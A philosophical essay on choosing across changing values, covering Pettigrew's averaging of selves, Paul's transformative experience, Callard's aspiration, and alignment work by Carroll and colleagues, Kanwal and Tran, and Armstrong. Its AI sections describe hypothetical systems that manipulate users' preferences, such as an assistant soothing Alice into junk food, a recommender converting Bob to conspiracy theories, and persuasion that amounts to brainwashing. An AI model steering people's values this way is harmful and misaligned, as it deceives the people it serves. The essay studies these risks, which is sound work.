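In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) works out the averaging version. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. Given his values at the time, he would have disliked parts of being a parent, such as having less time for his friends. But he had seen some of those friends become parents and start to value time with their child more. Under the orthodox theory of rational choice, he should decide by combining his beliefs with his values, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use the values he had or the ones he would acquire.

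He proposes treating a person as a group of selves, with the present self deciding for the group. In a shorter account, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he adds that the present self will eventually hand this power to the next one. Because the present self's decisions affect later selves, it should give their values some weight, though it may give its own a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is.

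Let *U*ᵢ(*s*) be the utility, or numerical value, that the self at time *i* gives to a possible course of events *s*, which includes the values the person has at each time. The utility for the group is then

*U*(*s*) = *α*₁*U*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*s*)

where the weights *α* lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For each option, the person works out the expected value of *U* using her present probabilities, and she picks the option that scores highest. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains why the other selves' probabilities don't need averaging too. If the person's present beliefs are in good order, they already take account of what she believes at other times.

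One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. The council job suits her as she is now, and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects to value conformity more if she becomes a police officer. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than the council job suits her now.

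Suppose, using invented numbers, that the council job would leave Aneri's values as they are and is worth 8 to her both now and later. Police work is worth 3 to her present self and 9 to the officer she would become. With equal weights, police work scores (3 + 9)/2 = 6, so she should work for the council. If the officer's values have weight *w* and her present values have weight 1 − *w*, police work scores 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w*. This is more than 8 only if *w* is more than 5/6, which means counting the officer's values more than five times as heavily as her present ones.

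The officer has no say about the council job, because if Aneri takes it, the officer never exists. Averaging therefore compares how well each life suits the selves who would live it, and a blissful later self can outweigh an appalled earlier one. If some third job would turn Aneri into a lotus-eater who rated her life at 20, the average would be 11.5, and under this rule Aneri should take the job even though it is a trap. She avoids it only if the lotus-eater's rating has a low weight or scores are capped. With a cap of 10 and equal weights, for example, that life would average at most 6.5.

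Past selves count only if the present self is benefiting from their sacrifices. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to be a musician, then lost all interest and turned to particle physics. If her years of practice didn't help her get a place to study physics, she presumably owes her earlier self nothing and can turn down the band her friends are forming. A doctor who no longer cares about medicine, but lives on a salary that her younger self's night shifts made possible, may owe that younger self something. The young Russian has a weaker claim, since the landowner inherited his estates rather than gaining them through anything the young man gave up.

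### Putting different selves on one scale

Aneri can average two selves' utilities only if both use the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging northern temperatures in Celsius with southern ones in Fahrenheit. A utility scale has no natural unit, so doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change her preferences. But if the officer's utilities are doubled, her 9 becomes 18, police work averages 10.5, and Aneri should join the police. The officer would make the same choices on either scale, so her choices can't show whether 9 or 18 is right.

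Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem in comparing different people. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines a reply that dates to work by the economist John Harsanyi in 1953. The reply relies on preferences between situations that include a person's own preferences. For example, someone might prefer being a police officer with an officer's values to being a conservationist with a conservationist's. Applying this to Aneri raises the question of which of her selves should do the comparing, because she might answer differently before and after her training.

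A simpler method, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. This treats the selves equally, but a man who has trained himself to care about very little then counts for as much as the fanatic he used to be. Another method measures preferences against something the selves agree about. If both Aneris mind a toothache equally, each can say how many toothaches she would put up with to get the job she prefers. This should work better for two selves of one person than for two strangers, since the selves usually have more in common, but it works least well when the change is deepest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also points out that some of a person's values may not be comparable even with each other, in which case no single number captures what even one self cares about.

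The result of averaging may also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew's example is adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. If he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes outcomes by Sophie's temperament and by what he will learn about it over ten years, he calculates that adopting scores 0.

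The arithmetic in his 2018 draft doesn't support this. A third of the probability goes to cases where he ends up certain but wrong about Sophie's temperament, which his own set-up rules out. With the right probabilities, adopting scores 2 on both descriptions. The problem can still arise if the weights depend on how things turn out, for instance because selves that have changed more count for less.

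His remedy is to describe outcomes in so much detail that no past, present or possible future self would care about anything left out. This would be hard for people to do because, as Ammann argued, they keep encountering things they had never conceived of.

### Choosing the weights

Burri objects that the theory leaves the weights almost entirely open, since it strictly requires only that they add up to one. In her example, Fernando can sign up now for a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, and he can't reverse the decision later. He would like to sign up, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

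Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for instance those who share more of its memories and values. This closeness is Parfit's idea of connectedness, and giving it weight helps stop people from abandoning their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy.

Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer the charities when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to the retired Fernanda because her values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but only because it allows almost any weights, so Fernanda can't use it to work out which self's values are better. Giving more weight to closer selves would also count against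 the heir to a slave plantation if he turned against slavery.

The theory is more useful than these serious limits suggest. Aneri only needs to know whether the weight for the officer is above five sixths, and few people would put it that high. Burri herself recommends the book to people looking for practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### Giving every self a veto

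A unanimity rule allows only what every self approves. It needs no weights or common scale, because each self compares the options by its own values and nobody adds up the results.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose such a rule for AI systems that influence what people want. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

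Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts in a series of steps and gets a numerical reward for each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. They add a variable, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, which scores every step as the person would score it in that state. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world, so different selves can score the same step differently. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

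Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, now or later, even if he becomes a believer. If he did become a believer, he would want to see them always, even if he later stopped believing. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob isn't yet a believer, and each later one scores 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps.

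Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system might have:

| Objective | Values that score each step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converting Bob, if his later approval outweighs his first reaction |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converting Bob, even with only one step |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leaving Bob alone, or keeping him a believer if he starts as one |
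| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Influence that those values favour, even if it moves him away from them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Only what leaves his preferences to develop as they would have anyway, which in most of the examples means doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, whatever it costs later |
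| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Whatever that set favours |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Only what none of them scores below doing nothing |

Scoring by the initial values doesn't necessarily preserve them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, because that plan scores best by his original values even though it will destroy them. The poet he becomes dislikes the life and scores it at −10 a step.

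ParetoUD is the unanimity rule. A policy *π* is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

*EU*_θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*_θ(inaction) for every *θ* the person could reach,

where *EU*_θ is the expected total reward as scored by the values in *θ*. Several policies may pass. The system then has to pick one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by one set of values without being worse by another.

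This rule is appealing because nobody the person might become could complain that the system had made things worse. But a single objection blocks a policy, and objections are likely to increase with the number of selves a person might become. Inaction always passes, because it can't be worse than itself, and in Bob's case it is the only option that passes. If the council job is the default, Aneri can't join the police, because her present self prefers the council by 8 to 3. Likewise, the heir can't turn against slavery if his younger self objects.

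Even selves that never exist have a veto. Suppose someone could drug Alice into becoming a fanatic. The system then has to satisfy the fanatic, because she is someone Alice could become, even if nobody ever uses the drug.

Some changes may still pass. Teaching a child to read will affect what she cares about, and most of the adults she might become would be glad of it, though a strange enough one could still object. Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly to change. They suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

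### Judging a path from its end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be useful. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so someone has to govern that influence. They want the system to improve a person's well-being over a whole path *τ*, subject to five constraints.

The constraint they call reflective endorsement is a quantitative form of retrospective endorsement that evaluates the whole path by the person's values at its end. Let *θ*_T stand for her preferences at the final time *T*. The quantity *D*(*τ*; *θ*_T) measures how dissatisfied she then is with the path she took, and it is high if she thinks an easily available alternative would have been better. The path passes if *D* is no greater than a fixed tolerance, *ε*.

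A trap can easily pass, because the lotus-eater is content with his path at time *T* and his earlier horror does not affect *D*. In later work on nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, Pettigrew discusses a similar complaint from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. They object that a person may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed her values.

The constraint can also reject every option. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and she will regret writing a book that falls short of them. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it. Unless *ε* is large, the constraint rejects both choices.

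The result depends heavily on when *T* falls, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. If a woman joins a cult at 22 and leaves in disgust at 35, her change of values would pass with *T* at 25 and fail with *T* at 36. They mention two alternatives but do not develop them. One is to require endorsement over a window of time instead of at a single moment. If the window opens only after the woman has become a committed member, every self in it approves. Starting the window before she joined would include a self who objects, but starting it before the change in the new parent's case would give the parent's earlier self a veto.

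They also suggest adding up retrospective regret over time and discounting it. But once a person is in a trap, she has no regret to add up, whatever the discount rate. The sum would include any doubts she had on the way in, but it would miss someone who converted overnight and the woman who moved ten units from her original values in small steps, each of which she approved.

The other four constraints might catch what reflective endorsement misses:

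- **Inner coherence** limits the conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as short-term wants, practical goals, commitments and values. The lotus-eater has no such conflict. This constraint could even favour a trap, because dropping a value is an easy way to reduce conflict.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors that shape a person's preferences should not be likely to grow. This would stop a cult that relies on lies, but not a trap that involves no false beliefs.
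- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to preserve the person's ability to shape her own future, including her preferences, when it is unsure what she wants. This addresses lock-in directly. But it has less force when the system is confident, and someone in a trap may express very clear and stable preferences.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far the system's policy can move a person's expected preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time.

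Bounded influence does the most to prevent traps. Suppose the woman who moved ten units would have stayed at 0 under the baseline. If she can be at most 3 units from the baseline, she can't reach 4, however reasonable that move looks from 3. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits only distance, so she could move all three units in one step. The limit also applies whether or not anyone endorses the change, so it can stop a good change as easily as a bad one. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing with no intervention isn't enough when a person is already heading for something harmful, such as addiction.

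### When the agent influences itself

In both papers, an AI system acts and a person changes, but some of the results also apply to an agent deciding whether to change itself. One is normative ambiguity, which depends only on the scores that the different selves give. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same scores can fit a story in which the influence looks bad and another in which it looks good. Suppose a boy hates mathematics but would come to love it if someone kept making him do it. His scores could match Bob's, yet many people would want him to have the lessons. The scores would be just as ambiguous if the boy were deciding for himself whether to keep going, so he couldn't tell from them alone which self to trust.

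Their main theorem also applies to an agent changing its own values, because the proof doesn't require the system and the person to be separate. The theorem covers a simplified case with two sets of values and no way back from the second to the first. If the person can get a higher average reward in the long run under the second set than she ever could under the first, a system that adds up her reactions as they occur will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. An agent that judged its own life by how satisfied it was at each moment would have the same incentive. If a change caused it 1,000 units of distress at once and then added one unit of satisfaction a year, the gains would offset the distress after 1,000 years. An ordinary person would have no reason to make such a change, but an agent that expected to live for 5,000 years would.

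The unanimity rule carries over less well to a person, because it compares every policy with inaction. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define even for an AI system, but a developer can at least decide not to deploy one. A person has no such option, since her values may drift even if she does nothing about them. If doing nothing is the baseline, any drift passes automatically. If the baseline is keeping her values fixed, her present self can veto every change that it ranks below staying the same.

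Kanwal and Tran's rule has the same weakness when an agent applies it to itself, because the trapped self still gives the verdict. The agent also has to choose the tolerance *ε* using the values it already has, and may later revise it along with those values, whereas designers can fix *ε* from outside.

An agent may also have meta-values, or values about how its own values change. Many people, for example, care whether a change comes from argument or from hypnosis. The model that Carroll and colleagues use can't express meta-values directly, because its reward functions score actions and their effects on the world but not the move from one set of values to another. They list this as a limitation, and it matters more when an agent with meta-values is judging itself.

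## Does it matter how a change of values came about?

Someone who would accept a change of values brought about by argument, but reject the same change brought about by hypnosis, is judging the process. On a process view, whether a change is acceptable depends on how it came about, whatever the person ends up valuing. This view is attractive when a person's earlier and later selves disagree, because even if they never agree about the result, they might still agree that nobody should have used drugs to produce it.

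Ammann, who argued that people can't function without some value change, calls a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns procedures, so a voter can accept an election as legitimate even if they strongly dislike the winner.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann compares three people who come to value jazz. Daniel dozes off at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, because the friend he went with loves the music. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, shows Finley one video about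 it after another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, but most people would object only to how Elsa came to love it. Ammann attributes the difference to how much the person determined the process and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose.

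Finley's case is less clear. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for anything either, and the company designed its recommendations mainly to make money. Such recommendations can also encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and think. Ammann counts this change as partly legitimate. She offers her criterion as a starting point, not a complete account.

One of Ammann's readers pointed out that people absorb new values whenever they move to a new social group. They start by pretending to share the group's values, find that pretending is hard work, and end up sincere. A student who picks up her housemates' politics like this has done little to determine the process, and most people see nothing wrong with it. If Ammann's criterion is to fit ordinary social life, it has to allow a good deal of influence that nobody chose, provided that the person could have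 left.

### Choosing what one cannot yet judge

How a change of values came about matters more when a person can't assess the result in advance. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes experiences that teach people something they could learn in no other way and also change what they care about. In her thought experiment, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted assure you that you will love it, and that you have to become a vampire to understand why. Their advice is hard to weigh because the bite may have changed what they want. Paul thinks that having a child, joining the military or emigrating can have the same structure.

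Paul argues that a woman can't apply the orthodox theory of rational choice if her decision depends on what being a parent would be like for her. She doesn't know what the experience will be like or what she will care about once she has had it. Pettigrew's averaging method needs at least an estimate of how her later self will value her life, and on Paul's view she can't supply one from her own imagination.

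The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several objections to Paul's view. Harman thinks that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that caring for the sibling may already have transformed her. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems rational to look, even without knowing what the experience is like. Paul replies that a person who chooses this way relies on values that other people gave to the experience, and that a choice about who to become should rest on her own.

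The mystery box shows that a choice can be rational without that kind of knowledge. But choosing the box is safe only if looking inside doesn't change people's standards. Dracula's recruits also all report being glad they accepted, though becoming vampires may have changed the standards they judge by.

Paul's own solution is for the woman to choose for the sake of revelation, by asking whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become. If she does, she can choose rationally by a preference she already has. But joining Elsa's cult would also be a revelation, and the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Paul's solution gives the woman no way to prefer one revelation to another.

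### Working towards a value

Callard denies that people have to adopt new values blindly. Many parents spent years thinking and learning about children, and the decision to have them was one step among many. She calls this process aspiration. An aspirant works to acquire a value she only partly grasps, and acts on provisional reasons based on that partial grasp, which Callard calls proleptic reasons. Daniel is an aspirant because he goes back to jazz on the suspicion that it has some value.

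Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, addresses a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. According to the dilemma, an agent's new values either follow from her old ones, and so aren't really new, or are not her own work. Suppose a woman who values her health comes to value swimming. If her concern for health required this, she has only worked out what her old values implied. But suppose she used to hate swimming. She could have resolved the conflict by caring less about her health, and if nothing in her old values settled which way she went, the outcome was luck or somebody else's doing.

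One could reply that people create values by choosing between options they find equally attractive. Callard considers Sartre's young man, torn between looking after his mother and joining the resistance. If he already cares deeply about both, choosing his mother creates neither value. If we then ask how he came to care about them, we have to look to earlier and earlier selves, who are less and less able to create values.

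Callard also argues that nobody can acquire a value by endorsing it. A feminist may conclude from her other values that she ought to care about political activism, but this is only a judgement about what she should value, and activism may bore her as much as ever. When she examines a value she does hold, she can't help relying on it to decide whether it is worth holding. Callard accepts that people assess themselves in this way all the time. Reflective endorsement can still serve as a check on a change of values, but something else has to bring the change about.

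Callard begins to resolve the dilemma by separating two requirements. Continuity requires that the standards for one self depend on the standards for the other, since otherwise the change would be random. Novelty requires that the new self have some value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These conflict only if the earlier self must be the source of the standards. Callard makes the later self the source, so the earlier self's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the self it is trying to become. When Daniel hears only noise in a solo, he is listening badly by the standards of the jazz lover he later becomes.

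Ordinary causes, such as Daniel's curiosity and his friend's enthusiasm, can explain everything he does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. His later self provides only the standard for judging whether he is making progress.

An aspirant relies on people who already have the value she is trying to acquire, and relies on them less as she learns. She can't simply delegate to them, because until she has the value she can't be sure that she even wants it. A patient can leave the medicine to her doctor because she already knows that she wants a cure.

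Callard gives a convincing account of how a change can be both new and a person's own work. Her account is less helpful for deciding which changes to undertake, because people can aspire to bad values too. A young man may sense something noble in total obedience and work towards it for years, encouraged by mentors and fellow recruits. Once he has become a fanatic, he will say that this was what he wanted all along, and he will judge each step as progress by his new standards. Callard herself says that aspirants may give up known goods for something that turns out not to be good.

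### Values that someone else put there

Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, have their own reasons for caring how a person came to hold a value. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes psychological twins, two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed her values in the ordinary way, while a team of brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Both now approve of their values for the same reasons. If only the first is autonomous, the difference must lie in their histories, because their minds are the same.

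That is a serious problem for accounts of endorsement that look only at a person's present attitudes. As Cyr notes, a popular objection to Frankfurt's account is that a manipulated person can satisfy all its conditions. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, it doesn't matter how he came to have it.

Others look for some defect in the brainwashed twin, such as an inability to question herself. Weimer replies that the brainwashers could leave that ability intact and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them and rarely questions them.

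The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued since the 1990s that it matters how a person came to have their values. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) describes an exceptionally nice woman who has worked hard to become that way. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. Mele argues that she isn't morally responsible for what she does, because her old values ruled out even wanting to do it, she was responsible for having those old values, and whatever might now restrain her also comes from the manipulators.

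In his earlier work on autonomy, which Weimer summarises, Mele gives two conditions that together help to show that a value is not authentically a person's own. The first is that she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her principles. The second is that, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. These conditions are close to the two parts of Ammann's criterion, and Elsa seems to meet both.

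In another of Mele's cases, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction first-hand. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the craving, but by then she can't. So even when a desire has an acceptable origin, such as a free choice, a person can lose control of it.

A person's values may be her own even if she has no history. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own, although she did nothing to acquire them. He therefore requires only that a person's history be free of certain kinds of manipulation, not that she formed her values herself.

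John Christman's test of autonomy depends on the person's own reaction to how a desire or value developed. In 1991, he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved, and if the approval didn't result from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. He extended the test to values and character traits in a reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). By 2007 he had revised it so that a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on it at length in light of how she came by it.

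On this test, Finley might learn how the recommender system works and keep listening, unbothered. Elsa might discover what was in the tea and feel that her love of jazz was never hers. But Weimer objects that her reaction depends on her present psychology, which the manipulators may have shaped. If the cult has taught Elsa that the drugs freed her from a shallow former self, she will be grateful for them. Christman's test can expose manipulation that works only while it stays secret, but it is much weaker against manipulators who also teach their victims to approve of the method, as competent ones presumably would.

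### Upbringing and antidepressants

Nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach a girl to share and to tell the truth long before she can assess either value, and she can't slow the lessons down or leave. If Ammann's criterion applied strictly to children, every upbringing would be illegitimate. Later changes would be suspect too, because what her parents taught her to admire partly determines which new values she freely seeks out as an adult. Ammann plans to test her account on parenting and education, and it will need some adjustment to handle them.

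Mele's conditions handle this case better. A small child has few capacities for control that an upbringing could bypass and no settled values that it could overwrite, so his second condition matters most, which seems right. Parents who teach honesty with explanations leave their daughter able to question it at twenty, while parents who teach obedience through terror may not.

Christman's test also gives sensible results for many adults. A woman who traces her honesty to her father's praise will rarely disown it. A man brought up to think sex shameful may well disown his shame when he sees where it came from. But a woman who grew up where no girl had ever studied may feel no alienation when she learns that she never wanted to study because of that custom.

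Callard accepts that other people largely manage early childhood, and she says little about it. Even adult students can't direct everything that happens to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Morton that people may enter an elite university with no wish to protect the elite and graduate with a stake in doing so. They chose to enrol and could have left at any time, but they may never have noticed this change clearly enough to decide whether they wanted it.

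Drugs raise a different difficulty, and one of Ammann's readers tried several rules that failed to resolve it. His first rule was that a change is illegitimate if something physically rearranges the brain. This rules out changes caused by an iron bar through the skull or by heroin, but it also rules out those caused by antidepressants, which may restore a depressed man's interest in his friends.

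It is not enough that he takes the drug voluntarily, because he might agree to it and have a rare reaction that changes him in ways he never expected. Requiring him to approve of the effects in advance, which the reader considered next, is not enough either. He might knowingly accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent more like a mass murderer, and he would then be slightly more willing to take the next one.

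Ammann's criterion works well for ordinary antidepressant treatment. The patient chooses the treatment and can usually stop it with his doctor's help. He had no such control over the depression, which also changed what he cared about. The drug bypasses his reasoning as completely as the cult's drugs bypassed Elsa's, so bypassing reason can't be what makes a change wrong. But if he is too ill to decide, his doctors have to ask what he wanted before he fell ill or would want if he recovered. This is again a question about his earlier and idealised selves, and examining how the change came about can't settle it.

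The case of the murder pills is harder for her. The man chooses to take each pill and could stop after any of them, but each one weakens his motive to stop. The ability to change course protects people only while they still have values that would lead them to use it.

### The bridge and the button

Another reader gave Ammann a case where being unable to stop looks harmless. A woman has to cross a hanging bridge, and she risks injury if she stops in the middle. In the same way, a person may want a change of values that nobody could safely interrupt. The reader argued that if the person's present and idealised selves would both endorse the change, it is acceptable even though it isn't legitimate.

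Ammann took this point seriously and agreed that people can sometimes do better by committing to finish. But she doubted that there is a single idealised self to consult, and even if there is, the woman at the end of the bridge doesn't know what it would say. Alice, too, must have thought she was crossing a bridge when she started taking heroin.

The value of being able to stop depends on how often people would stop for good reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people begin a demanding training that will change their values. For 80 of them, both the earlier and the later self would endorse the result, and the other 20 would end up in a trap. If leaving is possible, all 20 get out in time, but 40 of the others get discouraged and leave too. Being able to leave then prevents 20 bad changes but also 40 good ones, which is worth it only if a bad change does more than twice as much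 harm as a good one does good. That is surely the case for heroin, though it may not be for a course in jazz appreciation.

Ullmann-Margalit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests making such changes in smaller steps. People who are thinking of marrying can live together first, so that the change is less abrupt and they can still back out. This works for some changes, but not for becoming a parent, which people can't try out first.

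Ammann accepts that her standard will rule out some good changes. Her example is a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war. She would not allow it unless it somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for every person affected. Refusing could lead to an enormous number of deaths, but she thinks people who give up on legitimacy risk something much worse.

This is a reasonable defence, but it appeals to results. People who are often wrong about which values are best, and who can't be sure who will control the next button, have good reason to forbid such buttons altogether. The merits of the new values also matter. A button that made everyone cruel would bypass people in the same way as the peace button, and it would plainly be worse. A man can also become racist by reading on his own, free to stop at any time. Ammann can accept both points, since she claims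 only that the process makes a moral difference apart from the merits of the new values.

### Can anyone define coercion?

Anyone who wants to forbid illegitimate changes of values has to say which changes are illegitimate. The designer of an AI system that learns what people value from their feedback might forbid it to coerce anyone, or allow it to use only relaxed conversation. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong is dubious about both rules. Both require definitions of "coercion" or "relaxed conversation", and he thinks that anyone who could supply them would already be closer to solving the problem directly. The rules also assume that limits that work for humans would work for a far more capable machine.

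*New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrates the second worry. Hardly anyone objects to ten minutes of pleasant conversation with a person who disagrees with them, but most people object to brainwashing that leaves its victims obedient and ready to betray their ideals. An AI system might be able to brainwash someone through such a conversation. People who say they are happy to have these conversations may be assuming that ten minutes of talk can't do very much.

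The worry about definitions proves less than Armstrong suggests. Courts judge duress in contract cases tolerably well without a definition that covers every case. But they mostly deal with familiar kinds of pressure, applied by people of roughly ordinary abilities. A system searching for a permitted way to change someone's mind will tend to find methods that no court has considered.

His second worry is harder to answer. If a conversation is acceptable only because it normally has modest effects, people who approve of the process are already judging it by its results. A designer could limit how far one conversation may change someone, but that limit would concern the results as well as the process.

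### The harm of preventing change

Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate value change is also a harm, which is a reason not to prevent every change whose origins look doubtful. A society that stopped people like Daniel from pursuing new interests would violate their freedom by subjecting them to arbitrary power and preventing them from shaping their own lives. Following John Stuart Mill, she adds that people need room to correct mistaken values. Akhlaghi, a philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that there is a moral duty not to interfere when people choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become.

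These arguments establish a presumption against interfering, which is weakest when the person's choice is least free. A friend does nothing wrong by talking Elsa out of her first meeting with the cult. By the tenth meeting, her choice to attend may be less free, and a friend who hides her car keys beforehand might be helping her.

People can also obstruct change without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", which begins when people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. What people value guides what they notice. Once a university measures learning by grade averages, students and teachers pay more attention to whatever raises grades and less to curiosity or wisdom. They then have fewer experiences that might show them what the measure leaves out. Ammann grants that grades are useful for comparing students across subjects,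 and she claims only that such narrowing tends to happen.

She expects advanced AI systems to strengthen the effect. A human recruiter may meet an odd candidate and realise that the job needs something the advertisement never mentioned. A system that screens applications by the firm's written criteria will reject that candidate, and the more accurate it is, the more reliably it will do so.

One reader replied that what Ammann calls value change is only a change of means, much as Stigler and Becker argued about tastes. But Daniel came to love jazz for its own sake, and he had no earlier value that required it. Ammann also imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. An assistant that goes by the tastes George already has may serve him very well for years, but it would never have sent Daniel back to a kind of concert that had put him to sleep.

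## How can an agent limit how far its values move?

An assistant that suggests only hobbies close to George's existing tastes does limit how far his values move, but nobody chose that limit. An agent can also set one on purpose. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong suggests three ways to keep a process of revising values from ending up just anywhere:

- The process can carry a penalty that grows with distance from the original values, so that where it stops depends partly on where it began.
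- A designer can prevent the agent from rigging the process, which means steering it towards a result the agent already prefers.
- A designer can restrict the methods, for example by forbidding coercion.

Armstrong relies mostly on the distance penalty and the ban on rigging. He distrusts restrictions on methods because they depend on a definition of "coercion" and on persuasion being no stronger than a human's. The distance penalty has neither problem because it applies to the result, however the agent reached it.

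He calls the ban on rigging a partial measure, because values can still drift at random when nobody steers them. The ban still helps considerably, since a hundred random one-unit steps along a line typically take an agent only about 10 units from its starting point. But after ten thousand such steps it will typically be about 100 units away, so an agent that expects to last a long time also needs the penalty.

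The penalty requires a starting point, and human values are too vague to supply an exact one. Armstrong thinks rough comparisons are still possible. An agent that wants only paperclips is very far from any of us, one that wants only money is quite far, and a future in which recognisable human beings do recognisably human things is much closer. Such comparisons may be enough to rule out disasters, but they are too rough to show whether a young woman's values would move further if she became a nun or a banker.

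### Measuring the distance

Armstrong's more exact measure is the loss that an agent's original values suffer when an agent with other values takes over. Let *U* be the original values and *V* the altered ones, and let *E*_X(*U*) be how well things are expected to go by the standards of *U* when an agent with values *X* is in charge. The distance is then

*d*(*U*, *V*) = *E*_U(*U*) − *E*_V(*U*)

The measure assumes that both sets of values are utility functions, which Armstrong admits is false of people.

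Suppose a woman owns a hill and can leave it as forest, farm it or turn it into a quarry. At thirty she cares about wildlife, at forty about making a living from the land, and at fifty about profit. Each self scores the options from 0 to 10:

| Use of the hill | *U*: wildlife | *V*: a living | *W*: profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Farm | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Quarry | 0 | 9 | 10 |

At thirty, the woman would keep the forest, which she scores at 10. At forty, she would farm the hill, which her younger self scores at 9 because farms have hedges and birds. So *d*(*U*, *V*) is 10 − 9 = 1. Her older self scores farming at 10 and the forest at 0, so *d*(*V*, *U*) is 10. Going from wildlife to farming is a small move by her younger self's standards, but going back would be a large one by her older self's.

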